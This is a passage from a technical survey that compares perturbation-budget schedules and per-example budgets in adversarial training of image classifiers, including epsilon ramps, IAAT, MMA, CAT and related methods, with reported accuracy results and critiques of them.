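Both schedules raise natural accuracy by about 6 points on the small network but lower it on the WideResNet. The FOSC schedule gains 2.9 points there under PGD but only about half a point under C&W, and the curriculum loses 4.5 points under C&W. The baselines were also weak by later standards. With better settings, standard training of WideResNet-34-10 reached 56.60% under 10-step PGD in Pang and colleagues' tests, so tuning mattered more than the schedule.

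FOSC is a weak measure of attack strength in one respect. It is proportional to the size of the gradient, so it is also close to zero when the network barely responds to its input. Wang, Ma and colleagues found low FOSC values early in training and concluded that the network was overfitting to strong attacks. But a network with small gradients at that stage would also give low values, whether or not the attacks were strong.

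In a more direct test that doesn't depend on FOSC, they replaced PGD with the one-step attack for the first 20 epochs, and the final network was more robust. At least in their setup, full-strength attacks weren't needed at the start.

### Raising ε with a linear or cosine ramp

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, raise the budget itself. With d as the current epoch and D as the length of the schedule, their two ramps are

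$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\frac{d}{D}+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

$$\varepsilon_{\cos}(d)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

Any value above the target budget becomes the target, and any value below zero becomes zero. On CIFAR-10 they set ε_min to 0, ε_max to 16/255 and the target to 8/255. If D is the full 200 epochs, as their description suggests, both ramps reach the target at epoch 100, when the learning rate first drops:

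| Epoch | Linear ramp (255ths) | Cosine ramp (255ths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 75 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 to 200 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The cosine ramp spends longer at very small budgets and then catches up.

### Why a large ε could make training harder

The theory starts with linear models. Suppose that each input is a single number, +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and that the model multiplies it by a weight w. For a positive w and a budget ε, the worst-case logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−w(1−ε))). With ε = 0.6, a weight of 5 gives a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.69 for a weight of zero. With ε = 1.2, the attack can push each input past zero, and the same weight gives a loss of 1.31. The best weight is now zero, which makes the model give the same answer for every input. Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough ε has this effect on linear models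 with any number of classes.

The proof doesn't apply to deep networks, but deep networks usually start with weights close to zero, so they could get stuck there in a similar way. In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a larger ε produced smaller gradients during the first 2,000 updates. The weights moved less and the training error fell more slowly.

Late in training the problem is the reverse. If the loss is smooth enough, its gradients at two settings of the weights satisfy

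$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constants L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the image, respectively. As the two weight settings get closer, the first term on the right shrinks to zero but the second stays the same. A tiny change in the weights can move the worst-case image from one side of the permitted region to the other, a distance of 2ε, and change the gradient abruptly. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

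The inequality allows such jumps but doesn't prove that they happen. Gradients in the last 2,000 updates did grow with ε, though, and the networks ended up in sharper minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss more. A ramp can't remove this problem late in training, because it ends at the same ε.

Small networks also risk having a whole layer stop responding to its input. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit is dead if it outputs zero for every training image. If every unit in a layer is dead, the later layers always receive the same input, so the network gives a constant answer. No gradient passes back through that layer either, so the earlier layers stop learning. Adversarial training tends to favour dead units, since an attack can't change their output.

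On MNIST with ε = 0.4, Liu and colleagues' smallest networks failed to train with a fixed budget but trained well with either ramp. These networks were two and four times as wide as the smallest one in Mądry and colleagues' capacity experiments, and otherwise had much the same design. Some collapses that look like a lack of capacity may therefore occur because training fails to find a good solution that exists. The ramps also worked over a wider range of learning rates. Warming up the learning rate wasn't a reliable substitute.

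### Do ramps help ResNets on CIFAR-10?

Liu and colleagues report lower robust error on CIFAR-10 when the budget ramps up during training. The table gives error rates, with the last two columns showing results against 100 steps of self-adjusting PGD, first with cross-entropy and then with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.

| Network and budget | Natural error (%) | Robust error, cross-entropy (%) | Robust error, scale-free loss (%) |
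|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, fixed | 18.62 | 57.26 | 56.60 |
| ResNet-18, linear ramp | 18.55 | 55.69 | 55.45 |
| VGG, fixed | 28.25 | 58.18 | 58.65 |
| VGG, linear ramp | 23.56 | 57.74 | 58.39 |
| Three ResNet-18s, fixed | 21.00 | 50.29 | 50.98 |
| Three ResNet-18s, linear ramp | 20.26 | 49.73 | 50.68 |

For a single ResNet-18, the linear ramp lowers robust error by 1.57 points and hardly changes natural error. For VGG, an older convolutional design, nearly all of the improvement is in natural accuracy.

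The bottom two rows come from periodic adversarial scheduling, which resets the learning rate and the budget after epochs 100 and 150. It saves a network at the end of each period and combines the predictions of all three. This takes no extra training, but classifying an image requires running three networks. Most of the gain comes from combining networks. Robust error falls by about 7 points even with a fixed ε, and increasing ε gradually lowers it by only another 0.56 points.

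Pang and colleagues found no benefit from gradually increasing the budget. Their ResNet-18 had 48.51% AutoAttack accuracy with a fixed budget, and 48.44%, 48.17% and 48.48% when the budget grew linearly over 10, 15 and 20 epochs, respectively. Natural accuracy rose by at most 0.26 points.

One possible explanation is the choice of checkpoint. Liu and colleagues evaluate their single networks at the end of 200 epochs, whereas Pang and colleagues report the best checkpoint from 110 epochs. In Yu and colleagues' baseline, AutoAttack accuracy fell by 5.35 points between the best checkpoint and the last. A ramp that prevented just under a third of that fall would produce a gain like Liu and colleagues' at the last checkpoint without changing the best one. The smaller gain with three networks fits this explanation, because combining networks from shorter cycles probably reduces overfitting.

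However, two other differences could explain the results just as well. Liu and colleagues' ramp seems to have lasted 100 epochs, at least five times as long as any that Pang and colleagues tried. Their ResNet-18 also appears to be half the usual width, and on MNIST, ramps helped small networks most. Separating these explanations would require training the same network with short and long ramps and reporting both checkpoints for each.

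A long period at a smaller budget may be more useful for natural accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) tests a method that gives each image its own budget, with and without an early period of training at 4/255 that lasts until epoch 80. The early period raised natural accuracy from 84.39% to 86.85% and both measures of robust accuracy by less than half a point. In a second version of the method, natural accuracy rose by 2.93 points.

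### Vision transformers gain more, but not always

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, tried ramps because a small transformer, XCiT-N12, struggled in its first few epochs. They trained it on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255 and measured robust accuracy with self-adjusting PGD:

| Accuracy | No ramp | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 30 epochs |
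|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (%) | 48.46 | 52.04 | 54.62 | 56.10 | 56.12 |
| Robust (%) | 30.48 | 32.86 | 33.84 | 34.88 | 34.54 |

A 20-epoch ramp adds 7.64 points of natural accuracy and 4.40 points of robust accuracy. Overfitting can't easily explain these gains, because each result comes from the checkpoint that did best against the one-step attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that transformers need an easier start because they have to learn more from the data than a ResNet, which has local patterns built into its structure.

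On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the benefit nearly disappeared. A 10-epoch ramp raised the larger XCiT-S12's natural accuracy by 0.30 points and its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.66. Weaker data augmentation then added 9.42 points of AutoAttack accuracy, and stronger weight decay added another 3.00. The full dataset has about ten times as many images, so each epoch contains far more updates and a slow start takes up a smaller part of the run. The larger network may also have been easier to train.

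ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, failed to train with heavy augmentation, with or without an ε ramp. With light augmentation, stronger weight decay and a ramp, it reached 44.44% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training of DeiT-S, a transformer, had collapsed in an earlier group's experiments, but Debenedetti and colleagues trained it successfully without a ramp. They think it worked because they warmed up the learning rate for 10 epochs instead of 5.

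### Fine-tuning networks that were never robust

The largest gains come from robust fine-tuning, which adapts an existing network to a new task using adversarial training. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, started from six networks with ordinary pretraining, including transformers and ResNet-50, and adapted each to five datasets. Their budget at epoch t is α(t) times the target ε:

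$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the network trains on clean images for 12 epochs, on steadily stronger attacks for 25, and on full-budget attacks for the last 13. Some of the results at 4/255 are below. Swin is a transformer that processes an image in small windows.

| Network and task | Fixed: natural (%) | Fixed: robust (%) | Ramp: natural (%) | Ramp: robust (%) |
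|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft models | 7.70 | 4.80 | 73.80 | 32.00 |
| ViT, car models | 12.70 | 4.90 | 73.40 | 19.10 |
| ResNet-50, car models | 4.20 | 2.90 | 70.00 | 19.30 |
| Swin, varied objects | 79.97 | 57.16 | 85.43 | 56.39 |
| ResNet-50, dog breeds | 57.05 | 19.80 | 69.11 | 15.94 |

In the first three rows, the network barely learns the task with a fixed budget, and a ramp fixes this. In the bottom rows, fixed training works, and the ramp raises natural accuracy but lowers robustness somewhat. At 4/255, the ramp improved natural accuracy in all 30 combinations, but the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine of them. At 8/255, where fixed training usually failed, the ramp improved both measures in nearly every case.

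Ngnawé and colleagues measured these robust accuracies with self-adjusting PGD. When they retested Swin on aircraft and cars with AutoAttack, the ramp's robust accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed budget and reused those values for the ramp, so the comparison doesn't favour the ramp.

Their explanation is that strong attacks delay learning. Ordinary fine-tuning improves validation accuracy from the first epoch, but with the budget fixed at 4/255, accuracy didn't start to rise until around epoch 10 for varied objects, epoch 25 for cars and after epoch 30 for aircraft. The final network was worse when the delay was longer.

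The shape of the ramp matters too, as these results for Swin on cars at 4/255 show:

| Clean training ends (epoch) | Full budget starts (epoch) | Natural (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.20 | 31.90 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.30 | 40.30 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.10 | 48.60 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.90 | 1.40 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.70 | 43.20 |
| 25 | 50 | 84.30 | 24.80 |

Raising the budget from 0 (clean images) to 4/255 in one step at epoch 12 destroys what the network has learned, and the network doesn't recover. A gradual rise avoids this, but if it comes too late, the network has too little time to become robust. The most robust network here reaches the full budget halfway through training, earlier than in the default schedule.

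The order of the budgets also matters. Ngnawé and colleagues drew a random budget between 0 and 4/255 for each epoch, so weak and strong attacks came in no particular order. With this schedule, Swin reached only 30.10% natural and 7.90% robust accuracy on aircraft, compared with 73.80% and 32.00% with the ramp.

Instead of choosing T₁ by hand, one can wait until clean validation accuracy levels off, then raise ε steadily until training ends. With this schedule, Swin had 73.30% natural accuracy on aircraft, and its robust accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with the default ramp.

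A network with robust pretraining has much less need for a ramp. A robustly pretrained Swin fine-tuned on aircraft with a fixed budget of 4/255 reached 74.00% natural and 56.50% robust accuracy. The ramp raised natural accuracy to 77.20% but lowered robust accuracy to 49.90%. If a robust pretrained network is available, fine-tuning it with a fixed budget gives far more robustness than using a ramp on an ordinary one.

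### Certified training depends on ramps

Certified training aims for a guarantee that no permitted change can alter the network's answer. Interval bound propagation does this by following a range of values through the network instead of searching for a harmful image. If a layer has weights W and bias b, inputs with centre μ and half-width r produce outputs with

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| means that every weight becomes positive. The ranges can widen very quickly. If each unit has 100 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, one layer makes the half-width 10 times as large. Ignoring the activation functions, which trim the ranges, three such layers turn a budget of 8/255 into a range of about ±31. No real image could push every unit to its limit at once, but the bound allows for it.

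The resulting worst-case loss is huge, and the easiest way to reduce it is to shrink the weights towards zero, which leads to the same constant answer as in the linear example. At ε = 0, the ranges have no width and the loss is the ordinary one, so a ramp lets the network learn the task before the bounds start to dominate the loss. Ngnawé and colleagues trace the linear ramp in this kind of training to 2018 work by Gowal and colleagues, and such ramps have since become routine. Ramps are less necessary with PGD because it tests actual images, which can't produce such exaggerated losses.

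### When a ramp is needed

A ramp is most likely to help when a network trained at the full budget from the start barely learns. The clearest sign is a loss that stays close to the level of random guessing (2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for 1,000) for many epochs. This can happen with small networks, large budgets, transformers on limited data and ordinary pretrained networks on difficult tasks. An ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 learns just as well without a short ramp. Ngnawé and colleagues note that an earlier linear schedule for training from scratch also helped only at a large budget, 24/255.

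Even when training fails, a ramp may not help. *FrameShield* (2025) reports no significant improvement from ramping ε from 0.1/255 to 2/255 in a system that detects unusual events in video, although training at 1/255 and 2/255 was unstable. A ramp also can't help if no setting of the weights works at the final budget. In simulations of a simple vision transformer, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the training loss went to zero when the perturbation was a tenth the size of the signal, but didn't fall when it was half. Those simulations used fixed budgets, so they don't show whether a ramp would have made a difference.

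Trying a ramp takes little extra compute and can save some. In Ngnawé and colleagues' schedule, the first 12 of 50 epochs need no attack. With 7 attack steps per image in the other epochs, skipping the attack in the first 12 saves about a fifth of the gradient computations.

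## Should each training example have its own budget?

A schedule changes ε during training but still gives every image the same ε at any moment. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that a shared ε is too large for some images and too small for others. In their example, changes of about 8/255 can make a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird resemble a deer. If the network learns to answer "bird" for everything within that budget, it will misclassify real deer that resemble the altered picture. A clear picture of a deer still looks like a deer after much larger changes, so the network could learn to withstand more than 8/255 on that picture without losing natural accuracy.

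The attack created the deer-like image, which is not in the dataset. The example is therefore about how altered pictures look to people, and we can't infer from it how far apart real photographs of different classes are.

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the harm of too large a budget with two groups of points that a straight line can separate, leaving a gap of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with ε = 1 finds nearly the best line. With ε = 4, no line can stay far enough from every point, so training sacrifices some of them and ends up with a much worse line. A smaller budget for every point would also solve this problem. Individual budgets have an advantage only if some examples can tolerate a larger budget than others.

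### Raising and lowering ε after each epoch

Balaji and colleagues' method, instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), stores a budget for every training image. It updates the budget once per epoch:

1. Attack the image with its stored budget plus γ. If the attack fails, this larger budget is the candidate.
2. If the attack succeeds, try again at the stored budget. If that attack fails, the stored budget is the candidate.
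3. If both attacks succeed, the candidate is the stored budget minus γ.
4. Move the stored budget part of the way towards the candidate:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}}+\beta\,\varepsilon_{\text{candidate}}$$

On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9/255 and β is 0.1. An image with a stored budget of 8/255 has three possible outcomes:

| Result of the attacks | Candidate (255ths) | New budget (255ths) |
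|---|---|---|
| Fails at 9.9 | 9.9 | 8.19 |
| Succeeds at 9.9, fails at 8 | 8.0 | 8.00 |
| Succeeds at both | 6.1 | 7.81 |

The smoothing limits each change in an image's budget to 0.19/255, so the budget needs at least 16 epochs to rise from 8/255 to 11/255, roughly where the average settles. The search also adds one or two attacks per image to the one used for training, so each image needs 20 or 30 attack steps per epoch instead of 10.

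An untrained network guesses at random, so most attacks on it succeed and the budgets would shrink before it had learned anything. To avoid this, IAAT first trains with a fixed budget of 8/255, for 5 epochs with ResNet-18 and 10 with the WideResNet. Without this warm-up, ResNet-18 has higher natural accuracy (89.62% instead of 87.26%) but is 3 points less robust.

The table compares IAAT with standard training at 8/255. Robust accuracy is against 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255.

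| Network and dataset | Standard: natural (%) | Standard: robust (%) | IAAT: natural (%) | IAAT: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.20 | 42.36 | 87.26 | 41.16 |
| WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.85 | 44.84 | 91.34 | 46.54 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 55.11 | 19.91 | 63.90 | 17.11 |
| WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-100 | 59.58 | 25.49 | 68.80 | 24.36 |

Natural accuracy rises by 4 to 9 points, and robust accuracy usually falls by 1 to 3. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as noise and blur also rises, from 73.73% to 78.82%.

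The WideResNet's apparent gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 is less certain. Its accuracy on images designed to fool a separately trained copy was 58.20%, compared with 62.77% for the standard network, and Balaji and colleagues didn't test it with AutoAttack.

Since the average budget is about 11/255, smaller attacks overall can't explain the higher natural accuracy. The gain may come from giving ambiguous images smaller budgets and clear images larger ones. But IAAT also trains on an image without attacking it if the network gets the unaltered version wrong, which could raise natural accuracy even with a fixed ε.

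On ImageNet, the standard network trained at a fixed 16/255. The results for ResNet-50 depend heavily on the test budget:

| Test budget | Fixed 16/255 (%) | IAAT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (natural accuracy) | 50.99 | 62.71 |
| 4/255 | 50.89 | 61.52 |
| 8/255 | 49.11 | 54.63 |
| 12/255 | 44.71 | 39.90 |
| 16/255 | 35.82 | 22.72 |

These attacks try to make the network choose a specific class, picked at random from the 999 wrong ones. That is much harder than causing any error, which is why an attack at 4/255 does so little damage. IAAT does better than fixed-budget training against attacks up to 8/255 and worse from 12/255. A smaller fixed budget might also do better against small attacks and worse against large ones, but the ImageNet comparison includes only one fixed budget, 16/255.

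The update rule also treats an ambiguous image the same as one the network hasn't learned yet. Attacks succeed easily on both, so both get small budgets. The unlearned image then gets less of the training that would make the network more robust on it. Balaji and colleagues show examples of small-budget images that look ambiguous to people, but they don't measure what share of small-budget images do.

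### Max-margin training

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, set the budget by measuring how far each image is from an error. An image's margin is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it:

$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_\theta \text{ misclassifying } x+\delta$$

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training increases these margins up to a limit, d_max:

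$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i\in S^+}\max\big(0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\big)+\beta\sum_{j\in S^-}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_j),y_j\big)$$

S⁺ contains the images that the network gets right without an attack, and S⁻ contains those it gets wrong. If d_max is 12/255, an image with a margin of 5/255 adds 7/255 to the first sum. An image with a margin of 14/255 adds nothing, so this sum does not push its margin higher. For images in S⁻, MMA minimises the ordinary loss.

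It isn't obvious how to change the weights to increase a margin, because the margin is the result of a search. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the nearest misclassified point increases the margin, provided the update is small enough. At that point, the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class have equal scores. Once an update gives the correct class the higher score there, an attack has to move the input further to cause an error.

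In effect, MMA is adversarial training with each image's ε set to its current margin. It finds the margin by running PGD and then searching along the line between the original image and the attacked one. For example, if the network is wrong at 8/255 and right at 4/255, the search tries 6/255 next. The training loss for a correctly classified image gives two-thirds of the weight to the attacked version and one-third to the clean one.

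Ding and colleagues use margins to explain how training with a fixed budget can go wrong. If ε is no larger than the margin, standard adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, it raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink. For example, if an image has a margin of 3/255 and the training budget is 8/255, an update can reduce the loss at 8/255 without correcting the answer there, while raising the loss nearer the image so that an attack now succeeds at 2/255.

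To check this, they tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images under the ℓ2 norm. With a fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images ended training with margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% with MMA. The fixed budget seems to have failed on more of the hard images. However, 2.5 is about five times the usual ℓ2 budget, so the task was unusually hard.

The next table gives their ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 against many runs of PGD and attacks transferred from other networks. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

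| Training | Natural (%) | Robust at 8/255 (%) | Robust at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 8/255 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
| Fixed 16/255 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| Fixed 24/255 | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59 | 43.42 | 11.45 |
| MMA, d_max = 20/255 | 86.56 | 46.89 | 16.55 |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 52.92 | 18.23 |

MMA training works even when its limit, d_max, is poorly set at 32/255, while training with a fixed budget of 24/255 gives a network that does no better than guessing. Ramping up the fixed budget over 50 epochs also makes training work at 24/255, with 58.36% natural accuracy. At the usual test budget of 8/255, though, MMA barely beats standard training, and it is 5.7 points less robust than TRADES, which uses a fixed budget. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network, so its design and training may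 differ from theirs in other ways.

MMA does worse than standard training under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* reports 44.52% for MMA and 51.92% for standard training on WideResNet-34-10, although natural accuracy is almost the same (86.29% and 86.21%) and MMA is a point ahead under PGD. One likely reason is that MMA trains on points that the network only just misclassifies. Yu and colleagues saw a smaller drop of the same kind when they weakened the attacks on easy targets.

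### Customized budgets and softer labels

Cheng and colleagues' method, Customized Adversarial Training (CAT), starts every image at a budget of zero. Each time an image comes up, CAT attacks it with a budget 0.005 (about 1.3/255) above the stored one, and stores the larger budget only if the attack fails. CAT caps budgets at 8/255, which an image can reach after seven failed attacks. The same attack also supplies the training image, so the search adds almost no computation.

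CAT changes the label along with the budget. Cheng and colleagues reason that if an attack moves an image to the boundary between two classes, a good network should give each class a probability of one half. They therefore mix the correct label y with random class probabilities u:

$$\tilde{y}_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

With c = 10, an image with the full budget of 8/255 keeps 69% of its original label, and the other 31% is spread at random over all ten classes. An image with a budget of 2/255 keeps 92%.

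Cheng and colleagues report that a WideResNet trained with CAT on CIFAR-10 reaches 93.48% natural accuracy and 73.38% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Such a good result is hard to believe from the original images alone, because Bartoldson and colleagues needed far more data and a much larger network to reach a similar figure under AutoAttack. CAT's robust accuracy also drops to 61.88% under the C&W attack, which suggests that the soft labels make the network hard for PGD to attack without making it equally robust to other attacks. A second version adds a C&W-style term to the training loss and gets 71.67% under C&W, but Cheng and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for either version.

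Their ablation gives little support to individual budgets. On a VGG-16 network, individual budgets and soft labels significantly improved robust accuracy only when combined, and soft labels are the part of the method most likely to make PGD results misleading.

### Stopping the attack after a misclassification

Friendly Adversarial Training gives every image the same ε but ends many attacks early. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, look for the least harmful altered image that still fools the network:

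$$\tilde{x}=\arg\min_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),y\big)-\min_{k}\ \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),k\big)\ge\rho$$

The condition requires the loss for some wrong class k to be at least ρ lower than the loss for the correct class. Yu and colleagues also use a ρ, but theirs doesn't require a misclassification.

The method runs PGD and stops τ steps after the network first gets the image wrong. Suppose PGD has at most 10 steps and τ is 1. If the network fails after three steps, the attack takes a fourth and stops. If the network never fails, the attack takes all 10. Setting τ to 10 gives ordinary PGD. With a smaller τ, a vulnerable image gets a shorter attack, though not always a smaller change, because four steps of 2/255 can use up a budget of 8/255.

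Zhang and colleagues want to avoid what they call cross-over mixture, in which strong attacks push images of one class among those of another. They trained an 8-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of its seventh layer. The two classes were heavily mixed after full 20-step attacks but mostly separate after early-stopped ones. This is close to what the stopping rule guarantees, since it keeps each altered image near the boundary it has just crossed.

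Pang and colleagues retested the early-stopped attack on ResNet-18 with their own well-tuned settings. They raised τ by one at two points during training:

| Attack during training | Natural (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Early stop, τ rises at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.6 |
| Early stop, τ rises at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
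| Early stop, τ rises at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |

In the first schedule, natural accuracy rises by 4 points and AutoAttack accuracy falls by 1.9. PGD understates the loss in robustness by half. Some users may want this trade-off, but the network is less robust than one trained with full attacks.

### Setting the budget from the network's confidence

Searching for each image's budget takes extra attacks. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) avoids this by calculating ε from the network's output on the clean image:

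$$\varepsilon_i=e^{\alpha\,d_i}\cdot\frac{8}{255},\qquad d_i=p_{\text{correct}}-p_{\text{best wrong}}$$

The lead d is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, so it runs from −1 to 1. With α = 0.58, the value for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the budgets are as follows:

| Correct class | Best wrong class | Lead | Budget (255ths) |
|---|---|---|---|
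| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.0 | 4.5 |

Another argument for individual budgets, separate from Balaji and colleagues' concern about false labels, is that the same ε raises the loss less on an image the network already classifies well, so such an image needs a larger attack to be useful for training. Suppose an attack cuts the correct class's score lead by 2 in a two-class problem. The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.31 if the lead was 3, and from 0.31 to 1.31 if it was 1. This comparison holds when an attack of a given size reduces both images' leads equally, which may not be true in real networks.

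A second version replaces the lead with a measure of how far the other classes' probabilities are from the correct class's. This measure can't be negative, so no budget is below 8/255. Oddly, a confident mistake gets a larger budget than an uncertain answer. An image gets 8/255 if the network spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, but about 9.7/255 if the network puts all of it on one wrong class.

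Both versions start with a long period at 4/255 for every image and use individual budgets only for the last 30 of 110 epochs. The first version gives these results:

| Network and dataset | Standard: natural (%) | Standard: AutoAttack (%) | Individual: natural (%) | Individual: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.10 | 47.95 | 83.78 | 49.96 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.21 | 51.92 | 86.82 | 54.16 |
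| ResNet-18, SVHN | 92.27 | 45.94 | 91.45 | 49.73 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 48.83 | 17.91 | 51.21 | 19.75 |

This is the best evidence for individual budgets so far, because AutoAttack accuracy improves by about 2 to 4 points with little or no loss of natural accuracy. AutoAttack accuracy also improves in combination with adversarial weight perturbation, from 53.92% to 56.02% on WideResNet-34-10. SAAT added at most 0.71 points to the same method.

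Individual budgets reduce natural accuracy, but the early period at 4/255 offsets the loss. Without that period, the WideResNet's natural accuracy is 1.8 points lower than with standard training. The gain in robust accuracy comes mostly from the last 30 epochs.

Most training images have a positive lead by then, so the average budget is probably well above 8/255. Wang and colleagues' late increase to 10/255 for every image raised robustness less and lowered natural accuracy more, but the two experiments differ in several other settings. Separating the effect of individual budgets from that of a larger average budget would require an otherwise identical run that gives every image the same average budget.

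### Ranking images in fast training

Training with a one-step attack saves time, but its main danger is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand that attack but loses its robustness to PGD within a few epochs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested which images cause it. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, sorted each batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class, and raised one group's budget to 16/255 while leaving the rest at 8/255. The network tolerated the larger budget on the group with the highest confidence. Raising the budget of the group with the lowest confidence, which contained mostly misclassified images, made catastrophic overfitting more likely.

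Next they split each batch into 32 groups of four images. Lowering the budget to 4/255 for only the four images with the lowest confidence raised natural accuracy by 1.06 points, PGD accuracy by 0.47 and C&W accuracy by 0.41. Raising the budget to 12/255 for low-confidence images could again trigger catastrophic overfitting.

Their method turns this into a rule based on an image's rank r in its batch:

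$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{8}{255}+\frac{2}{255}\Big[\tanh(r_i-8)-\tanh(120-r_i)\Big]$$

For ranks in the middle, the two tanh terms cancel and the budget is 8/255. Only about eight images at each end of the ranking get a budget close to 4/255 or 12/255. Zhao and colleagues write that confident images get the larger budgets and that r counts down from the most confident image. Both statements can't be true, because the formula gives rank 1 a budget of 4/255. Their code presumably ranks the images from least to most confident.

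The full method also changes the labels and adds a smoothness term to the loss. Compared with TDAT, the earlier method it builds on, it raises accuracy under 10-step PGD from 56.36% to 60.44%. Accuracy under AutoAttack, the strictest test, hardly changes, going from 48.06% to 48.08%. Removing the individual budgets lowers natural accuracy by about 1 point, PGD accuracy by 0.9 points and C&W accuracy by 0.3 points. The budgets may help natural accuracy and stability.

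### Larger budgets for vulnerable images

Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling reverses the direction. Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling*, set each image's budget by

$$\varepsilon_x=\varepsilon_{\min}+\lambda\big(\alpha\,\tilde{g}(x)+\beta\,\tilde{H}(x)+\gamma\,\tilde{u}(x)\big)$$

The first term, g̃, measures how steeply the loss changes with the image. H̃ is the entropy of the network's output, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. The last term, ũ, measures how much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off. Each term is rescaled from 0 to 1 within the batch, and α, β and γ add up to 1. All three terms tend to be high near a decision boundary, so the images closest to being misclassified get the largest budgets.

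Mitkiy and colleagues report 85.0% natural and 53.1% AutoAttack accuracy for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.2% and 44.8% for their own standard training. That baseline is weak, because three other groups got about 52% under AutoAttack from standard training of the same network. Against their results, the gain in AutoAttack accuracy falls from 8 points to about 1.

There are other reasons for caution. The paper links to no code and gives no values for ε_min, λ or the three weights. It credits both IAAT and MMA to the wrong authors. It reports 50.5% AutoAttack accuracy for MMA, 6 points above MMA's result in the vulnerability-aware comparison. A follow-up, *Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling for Instance-Aware Adversarial Training* (Mitkiy, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), repeats all the baseline figures exactly but reports 50.8% for a fixed-weight version of the scheme, where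 the first paper reported 53.1%.

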